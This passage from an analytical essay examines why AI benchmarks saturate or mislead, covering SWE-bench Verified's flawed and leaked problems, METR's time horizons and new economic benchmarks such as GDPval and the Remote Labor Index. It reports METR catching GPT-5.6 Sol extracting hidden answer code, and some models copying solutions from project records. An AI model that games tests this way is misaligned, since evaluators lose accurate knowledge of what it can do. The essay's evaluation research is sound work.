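which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance and close to 0 when the gap is large. They count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

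If the top five models score between 85% and 90% on a test of 400 questions, the index is about 0.79, which is high. With 10,000 questions, it falls to about 0.32, because chance affects scores less on a larger test. The index treats a test as less informative than its size suggests, because it uses the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. With the ordinary formula, the gap between 85% and 90% on 400 questions would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

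The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. If the top five models on the 400-question test scored between 30% and 35%, the index would be about 0.89, higher than for the models near 90%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores, and say that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows the true ceiling. Their headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, is best read as a count of tests that no longer separate the top models, not of tests that AI has mastered.

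Even among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the factors together. The result for the number of questions partly follows from how the index is defined, as the example shows.

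Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI was one of the study's examples of a durable expert-made benchmark, but the best systems have since passed 95% on its second version, so "durable" may mean a few years at most. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy may also be worthwhile because it makes it harder for a model to score well by remembering the answers, even if it doesn't keep the best models' scores apart.

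### The cap on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to find out why a score has flattened. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. The tests check that the fix works and that the rest of the program still works.

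OpenAI had already cleaned this benchmark once. In 2024, it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and it kept 500. When progress slowed, it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those problems.

Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the instructions, so a programmer who fixes the problem correctly but calls the function something else fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem comes from a fix for three separate bugs, and the tests check all three even though the instructions describe only one.

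The 138 problems are 27.6% of the set, so the flawed ones are about 16% of it (0.594 × 0.276), or 82 problems. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to that limit. The slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then reflect a larger gain in ability. In the logistic formula, that rise takes about a third of a step of ability with a ceiling of 100%, but about one and a quarter steps, between three and four times as much, with a ceiling of 84%.

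The 84% is a rough figure. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. These estimates depend largely on how strict a reviewer is about what a programmer could reasonably infer from the instructions and the existing code. Evaluators also use different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, and that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. A system that solved 75% of 477 problems would score about 72% on the full 500 if it failed the other 23, so a difference of a few points between companies may not reflect a difference between their models.

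A system could score above 84% if the flawed tests reject only some correct solutions. A model passes one such test if it happens to call its function "get_annotation", and a model familiar with a project's naming conventions will guess the right name more often. A system could also score above 84% if the answers were in its training data. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. If those 31 problems are all among the 82, a system that solved them and every sound problem would score about 90%.

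OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word in some cases. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but its evidence counts against its own model as much as theirs.

A rising score near the cap is therefore no safer to interpret than a flat one, because the model may have seen more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed to have fewer leaked answers. It then audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test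 because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### A ceiling measured in hours

METR's time horizon seems to avoid saturation because it is measured in hours, which have no maximum. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for the model too, so METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

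That length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find where its success rate falls to half, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. So the measure does have a ceiling, set by the longest tasks, and a model near it gets a very wide interval instead of a score near 100%. In May, METR said it considered values above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

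The next month, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and excluding those attempts left METR with no data on them.

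Someone who used only the standard figures would see a fall from 12 hours in February to 11.3 in June and might think that progress had stopped. METR itself didn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review was for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions.)

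METR responded by finding harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results for public models. The new tasks included some that METR estimated would take people much longer than the old ones, and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The apparent standstill between February and June was therefore probably an effect of the old tasks, but it is still unclear how much models are improving at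 work that is hard to check.

Hours are a more natural unit than ECI points, but equal multiples of human time needn't be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range, and the later gain up to Opus 4.6 was more impressive. Progress therefore sped up on this measure, even though METR's chart shows a straight line.

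The human times are uncertain too. Some come from only a few people, and for some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they double. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

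### Whether benchmarks can keep up

METR said in May that its tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably, and it published results on harder tasks in November. For the six months in between, one of the most-watched measures of AI progress couldn't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. The practical harm from saturation is gaps like this one, which pessimists about benchmarks expect to become longer and more frequent as good tests take more money and time to build.

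Epoch AI's Burnham and Adamczewski give fairly convincing replies to the concern about money. Adamczewski agrees that harder tasks cost more to build, but thinks the value of knowing what AI can do rises as well. If every existing benchmark had saturated, a team with the only working one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham points out that there is also more money in AI to pay for benchmarks. But the companies with this money needn't share what they learn, and Burnham assumes they already have well-funded tests of their own. Public benchmarks could therefore get worse even if the companies' internal tests stayed good.

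Time is a harder problem, because AI systems improve while a benchmark is being built. Suppose a team takes six months to build one, and time horizons double every four months, as they did on METR's original chart. When the benchmark is ready, the best systems can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as they could at the start. If the team had aimed only slightly beyond the initial limit, the test would already be too easy. When Adamczewski built MirrorCode, many of the early tasks became too easy during development.

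AI can also help to build the tests. Adamczewski guesses, without much confidence, that it makes him about twice as fast. Cutting construction from six months to three would reduce the growth during that time from 2.8 times to 1.7 times. He also thinks that more engineers could have worked on MirrorCode at once. Burnham suggests that teams try a task by hand before building anything, and publish a small sample of the hardest tasks early to see how systems do. In Burnham's experience, AI doesn't yet have good taste in choosing tasks. He reviews every problem himself for Epoch's benchmark of unsolved mathematics, which limits how fast it can grow.

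A well-made benchmark can still last for a while. Experts checked one another's questions for GPQA, which came out in late 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. By Burnham's account, it took about two years to saturate. A test that AI does badly on can also be quick to make. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one in which staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems where in the instructions each part first appears. The best models got about 40%. Some tests, such as making a widely used program run faster, have no obvious maximum score.

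Even so, recent results give the pessimists some support. The same article suggested that long card games might be hard for AI, but scores on EBR-bench, Epoch's test of such games, started to climb within months. On GraphWalks, which tests keeping track of a lot of information at once, a single model, Claude Mythos, raised the best score from under 40% to 80%.

Burnham argues that a saturated benchmark is still useful, even if it is saturated on the day of its release, because it gives people a definite example of what AI can do, where before they only had an impression. This is right as long as the tasks are sound and the systems haven't seen the answers. A benchmark that all the best models pass is useless for comparing them, but it is still good evidence that AI can do those tasks.

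Benchmark quality is the bigger worry. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but about 16% of the problems still turned out to be flawed, and the recommended replacement was worse. Releasing small benchmarks quickly would shorten the delay, but small tests are bad at separating models with similar scores, and hasty ones are likely to contain more mistakes. Careful review takes time, and the systems improve in the meantime.

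Burnham thinks benchmarks will move towards larger projects in realistic settings, with people judging the results, perhaps in a contest every few months. Where possible, the judges could be people who already do this sort of judging. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders marked Google's solutions by the same process as the students'. Nobody could run such a test on a new model the day it came out, so scores would arrive more slowly than they do now.

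## Benchmarks built from paid work: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that benchmark scores had risen so much faster than AI's effects on the economy because researchers had expected too little of AI. Those who worked on language models around 2016 tended not to think that such systems could do economically useful tasks, so they made tests that were simple, cheap stand-ins for real work. AI then improved faster than they expected and became too capable for these tests before anyone had built tests of the work itself.

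If that is right, tests built from paid work should be more informative. Three such benchmarks came out in late 2025 and early 2026. GDPval covers office tasks, APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and the Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which score they saw, a reader might think that AI was nearly ready to take over office work or that it could do almost nothing people pay for.

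These tests can be expensive to grade. GDPval used nine expert comparisons of each model's work on each of 220 tasks, and it estimates that one review takes $86 of an expert's time. At that rate, grading one model could cost up to about $170,000.

### GDPval

To choose the occupations for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were done on a computer, with frequent and important tasks weighted more heavily. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

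Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done themselves. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. At least three reviewers checked every task. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and the launch scores are based on those 220. The average task takes a professional about seven hours according to the paper's text, or between eight and ten according to its summary tables. Half the tasks take five hours or less.

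In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a PDF report on an insurance claim, using two reports from field investigators and some images.

A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabeled versions of the finished work, and ranks the versions. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude's work often used the first person and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally mentioned itself by name.

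When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. Its strength was appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

Many of the losses were mild. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

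### APEX-Agents

Real offices are messier than GDPval's folders, which contain only what the task requires. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tried to recreate this by having professionals act out whole projects before anyone wrote a task. The professionals, who came from a marketplace run by the company Mercor, took roles such as partner, analyst and client. They spent 5 to 10 days on an imaginary assignment, such as advising a wellness company on which countries to expand into, and they sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides.

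What they left behind became 33 "worlds", which have an average of 166 files each, as well as mail, chat and a calendar. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that require those files, 160 each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has no web access and can't ask anyone where the right file is.

One of the shorter tasks asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of a company with the stock ticker KVUE, to two decimal places. The agent has to find the share price in a valuation model and divide it by the earnings per share in annual accounts with a particular date, and it fails if it opens the wrong accounts.

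Task writers estimated that the tasks would take 1.8 hours on average. Other experts did 96 of them from scratch in an average of 1.4 hours, compared with the writers' estimate of 1.7 hours for those tasks. These experts also found minor problems in 10% of the 96 tasks, which the team fixed before checking the other tasks for the same problems.

In APEX-Agents, an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each answer against about four criteria written by experts, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best agent at launch, passing 24.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%. Each agent tried every task eight times. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no agent solved more than 13.4% of them on all eight attempts. Many of the failures were therefore due to inconsistency, with agents failing tasks they had solved on other attempts.

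### The Remote Labor Index

The tasks in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) are jobs that somebody had already paid for. The research team, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per sample of past work. Each sample contains the brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. The team collected 550 projects this way, added a few dozen from other sources, and kept 240 after checking them.

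The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours on a project, but a few very long jobs raised the average to 28.9 hours. Prices were similarly skewed, with a median of $200 and an average of $633. One of the longest jobs took 60 hours and involved using photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features.

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need conversation with a client, teamwork, physical work or results that take months to appear. They also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". Excluding work that AI can already do is a sensible way to build a test that lasts, but it means that a score of 4% is not an estimate of how much freelance work AI could do.

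Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which version came from the AI. The team first tried lists of required points, like those in APEX-Agents, but found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team's rechecks are better evidence of careful grading. The team rechecked every success, and two authors rechecked AI work from 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. Because 50 is a small sample, the team estimated that up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong, which is more than double the best score at launch.

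Manus, a commercial AI agent, got that score by succeeding on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average project price. Agents did best at work such as sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. In the failures, evaluators found corrupted files, robotic voice-overs, houses that changed shape from one picture to the next, and a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

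### Why the scores were so far apart

The table summarises the three benchmarks. The February scores are from Brand and Burnham.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Where the tasks came from | Experts, based on their own work | Experts, who made them hard for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 2 hours | About 29 hours |
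| Materials | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files | Only what is needed |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | A short written answer | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | AI judge | Trained evaluators |
| Standard | A professional's version | A list of required points | The freelancer's version |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
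| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | – | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Task length can't explain the order, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and the middle score. The kind of output probably matters more. Models are better at text than at images, sound and 3D shapes, which make up most of the Remote Labor Index. Results within APEX-Agents also hint at this, since the three best agents scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower on tasks that required them to produce or edit a file than on tasks that only required a message.

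The choice of tasks also matters. GDPval filtered only lightly for difficulty, requiring that a task look like more than about five minutes' work. APEX-Agents' writers could test a draft task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then make it harder. On the finished test, each of those three models scored about 18%. The two models that did best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't among those the writers had used. Flash beat Pro, a larger model, by more than five points, which is odd. The writers may have tuned the tasks to the weaknesses of particular models, though Flash also used about eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as Pro did.

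Strict grading may not explain the low score on the Remote Labor Index, because its rule is in one respect the most lenient of the three. Its evaluators should pass work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's if a client would still accept it, but the same work would lose in GDPval. GPT-5 had a win rate of about 39% on GDPval, but it would have passed roughly 80% of the time if graders had failed only the work that the second group of experts called bad or catastrophic. APEX-Agents is strict in a different way, because missing one point out of four counts the same as missing all of them. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied 39.5% of the points on an average task but passed only 24.0% of the time.

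### Poor tools

Scaffolds lowered scores on all three benchmarks, though by different amounts. One of the Remote Labor Index's two original scaffolds was a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable free programs. The other had agents work through typed commands and strongly encouraged them to use particular AI tools for pictures, speech and video. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent that relied on the video tool, Google's Veo 3, produced videos with Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled text. GPT-5 completed four projects with typed commands and two with the desktop.

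In APEX-Agents, an agent starts with almost no tools and has to find and add the ones it needs. Across all the runs, agents made about 200,000 requests to add a tool, more than they made to read spreadsheets or documents and second only to requests to run code. Many of the tools repackage standard Python software that models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code would do better, which seems likely, though they didn't test it.

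GDPval ran models in a setting closer to the products that customers use, and a better prompt still improved their results. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had serious formatting errors. OpenAI's researchers wrote a long prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. It then did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but 64% of the slide decks still had serious errors.

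A poor scaffold could explain some of the corrupted files on the Remote Labor Index, but it is less likely to explain childlike drawings or floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. In 2025, AI was probably much worse at this kind of work than at office documents. The scores of 4% and 74% don't measure how much worse, because the benchmarks differed in too many other ways.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

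Scores on the Remote Labor Index were the lowest of the three, and their later rise is the best evidence of how much the low scores were due to the AI systems and how much to the tests. Each of the index's 240 projects is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so it helps to count successful projects.

| System | Projects completed | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% | Its own |
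| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% | Improved version of the original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 15 | 6.25% | Codex CLI, with a critic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 20 | 8.33% | Claude Code, with a critic |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 38 | 15.8% | Claude Code, with a critic |

The counts follow from the percentages on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In early July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Fable 5 had scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Its current score of 15.8% is what it would get by completing three of them.

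Small differences in this table mean little. A system that completes 6 of 240 projects could easily have a true success rate between 1% and 5%, so the order of the systems at launch was partly luck. The same goes for Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. But chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, and it can't explain the rise from 6 projects to 38.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from better models, because the set-up described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was very different from the one at launch. The original scaffolds stopped an agent after an hour by default and included little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

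A larger budget alone would have done little for the earlier agents. They spent an average of only $2.34 on each project and stopped when they thought they had finished, even if the video they had made was 8 seconds long. A second agent, the critic, addresses this by inspecting the work as a demanding client would and sending it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, and that the critic let them turn a larger budget into better results. GPT-5 had the same tendency on GDPval until OpenAI told it to look at its files.

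Running an old model in the new set-up, or Fable 5 in the old one, would separate the two causes. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report either test. But Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the models tested at launch, and it completed only nine projects, so those two changes alone didn't let models of that generation complete many projects.

Opus 4.8, run in the new set-up, completed ten more projects than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.8 was at least as capable, the new set-up added at most about ten projects for a model at that level, apart from chance. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Its budget in dollars was larger, but mainly because it costs more to run, and the Center for AI Safety chose both limits so that most projects would finish within them. On these figures, better models account for at least 18 of the 28 projects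 that the best score gained after February.

This arithmetic assumes that Fable 5 benefited as much from the new set-up as Opus 4.8 did. It may have benefited more, since a stronger model can make better use of 24 hours and a critic's feedback. In the one-hour set-up of 2025, Fable 5 might have scored far below 15.8%. But nobody would give a freelancer one hour for a 29-hour job, so the new set-up is the better test of what the model can do.

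Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. One project was to redesign a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable's ring looked much better than the ones earlier models made, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable's work and says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished.

The rise is also uneven across companies. Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects, fewer than some much older systems, though it was tested without the benefits of the July set-up.

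### Long projects weren't harder

In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. METR's time horizon relies on the same pattern.

On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The models could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it, but they took minutes to do some digital art and coding jobs that take a person hours. With so few successes, the exact slope is uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to turn the score into a time horizon.

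The two findings are compatible. GDPval's tasks mostly produce similar kinds of files, so a longer task often involves more of the same work, with more chances to make mistakes. The Remote Labor Index mixes very different kinds of work, and the kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes. A person may spend 30 hours on fiddly details that a program can handle in a few minutes, or ten minutes listening for a wrong note that a model can't detect.

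The shorter projects were no easier for AI, which also weakens the common explanation that scores were low at launch mainly because AI couldn't keep working for long enough. That explanation seemed natural because the projects took people four times as long as GDPval's tasks.

### Grading by people and by AI

OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety both tried to replace their human graders with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files in real programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its strictness on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their projects overall, as people had. Then they tried it on two models it hadn't seen before:

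| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. Someone who trusted it would have thought these models could do nearly a fifth of the projects. But it ranked the models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

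One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file, and AI agents are still bad at operating professional software. The judge therefore tends to have the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

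The way the researchers set the judge's strictness may have added to the problem. Most of the earlier models' work was bad in obvious ways, so a judge could match the human pass rate without being good at telling sound work from work that was merely polished. The newer models produced much more work that was polished but wrong.

GDPval's automated grader did somewhat better. Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by giving each verdict a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI's version, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

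1 − |first verdict − second verdict|,

averaged over many pieces of work. The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time by this measure, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random verdicts would give about 50%, so even the experts often disagreed about which version was better. The automated grader, which is built on GPT-5, was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full replacement for experts.

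APEX-Agents seems to be an exception. Its AI judge agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 747 points and marked all the experts' model answers correctly. But the judge's task is much easier, because experts have already decided what a correct answer must contain and the judge only has to check whether, for example, a number matches. This method works when a few facts determine whether the work is good enough. The Remote Labor Index had already found that a few facts can't determine this for design work.

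AI judges are therefore more useful for ranking models than for measuring how much work AI can do. The company Artificial Analysis uses Gemini 3 Pro to rank models in its version of GDPval. Gemini compares the models' work on the public tasks with other models' work but not with human work, so this version produces no win-or-tie rate.

People may also find grading harder as AI improves. At launch, evaluators on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes per comparison, because the mistakes were usually obvious. GDPval's experts spent nearly two hours, though the tasks were much shorter. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the AI's work improved, and suggested using more experienced people and giving them more time. Otherwise, human scores could drift upwards for the same reason as the AI judge's.

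Relying on human evaluators makes it hard to test new systems often, and the leaderboard has no scores for several of the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, the latter released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Better vision in particular should help with this sort of work, so the newest systems may well do better than 15.8%, the score of a model that Anthropic has since updated twice.

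## Whether higher scores mean more useful systems

Investment in AI and the revenue of the companies that sell it have risen along with benchmark scores. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham takes this as a sign that progress on benchmarks meant something. The usual claim is that scores correlate with economic utility, so systems with higher scores will generally add more value to paid work.

Plotting benchmark scores against revenue can't show whether higher-scoring systems are more useful, because both have risen year after year, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. The height of a child born in 2020 would also correlate closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other changes over the same period could raise revenue too, such as lower prices or customers learning what AI is good for. Better evidence comes from comparing models at the same date, or from giving different models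 to similar people and measuring their work.

### An experiment with 13 models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

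People with AI were much more productive. Their basic pay per minute, which depends only on speed once the work is acceptable, was $1.24, compared with $0.69 for people without AI. Their average grade was also higher, at 3.91 compared with 3.32. But this only shows that AI is better than no AI. To find out whether better models help more, Merali compared models by release date and found that time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released.

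That trend is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests. Its p-value is about 0.04, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 4% of the time if release dates made no difference. Merali also treats the people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the calculation includes those people, as it seems to, the 8% combines the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a newer one, and the benefit of a newer one could be a good deal smaller than 8%.

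Merali also compared models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Ten times as much compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but the p-value was about 0.31, so the true effect could easily be zero. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, but that split depends on this uncertain estimate. A projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years depends on the 8% trend continuing.

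Newer models helped most with analysis and writing, where the time per task fell by 10.7% for each year of model progress. On multi-step tasks that used outside tools, such as making a project chart and emailing it, the time fell by 4.8%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. However, the participants used a text chatbot with little access to tools, so this result is weak evidence about current agents.

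For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of answers that the models produced alone. The average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. Weak models scored about 3.5, and the best scored above 6. People working without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks, while people working with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved the weak models' drafts, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than those models produced alone.

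Merali suggests that people can only improve on drafts slightly better than their own work. But the participants may instead have stopped once an answer looked good enough, since finishing quickly paid well, or they may have given the models poorer instructions than Merali did and so never seen the better answers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, a benchmark that graded the models alone would have shown a large improvement that didn't appear in the finished work. When AI assists a person, the value of a higher score depends partly on what that person does with the output.

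### Academic and economic benchmarks

Another way to test the claim is to check whether the models that do best on academic benchmarks also do best on benchmarks of paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores on twelve benchmarks, all published by Artificial Analysis by July 2026. Zhu counts four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (which tests work done through typed commands), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (which test conversational agents). The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. The main analysis uses 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve. Some of these are the same model at different effort settings.

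Scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. The average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

To look for finer patterns, Zhu used factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing. In its simplest form, it describes each score as

score = loading × general ability + remainder,

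where the loading is a number for each benchmark that says how strongly its scores reflect general ability. If the economic benchmarks measured something of their own, their remainders would move together. A model that did better on GDPval than its general ability predicted would also tend to do better than predicted on Terminal-Bench.

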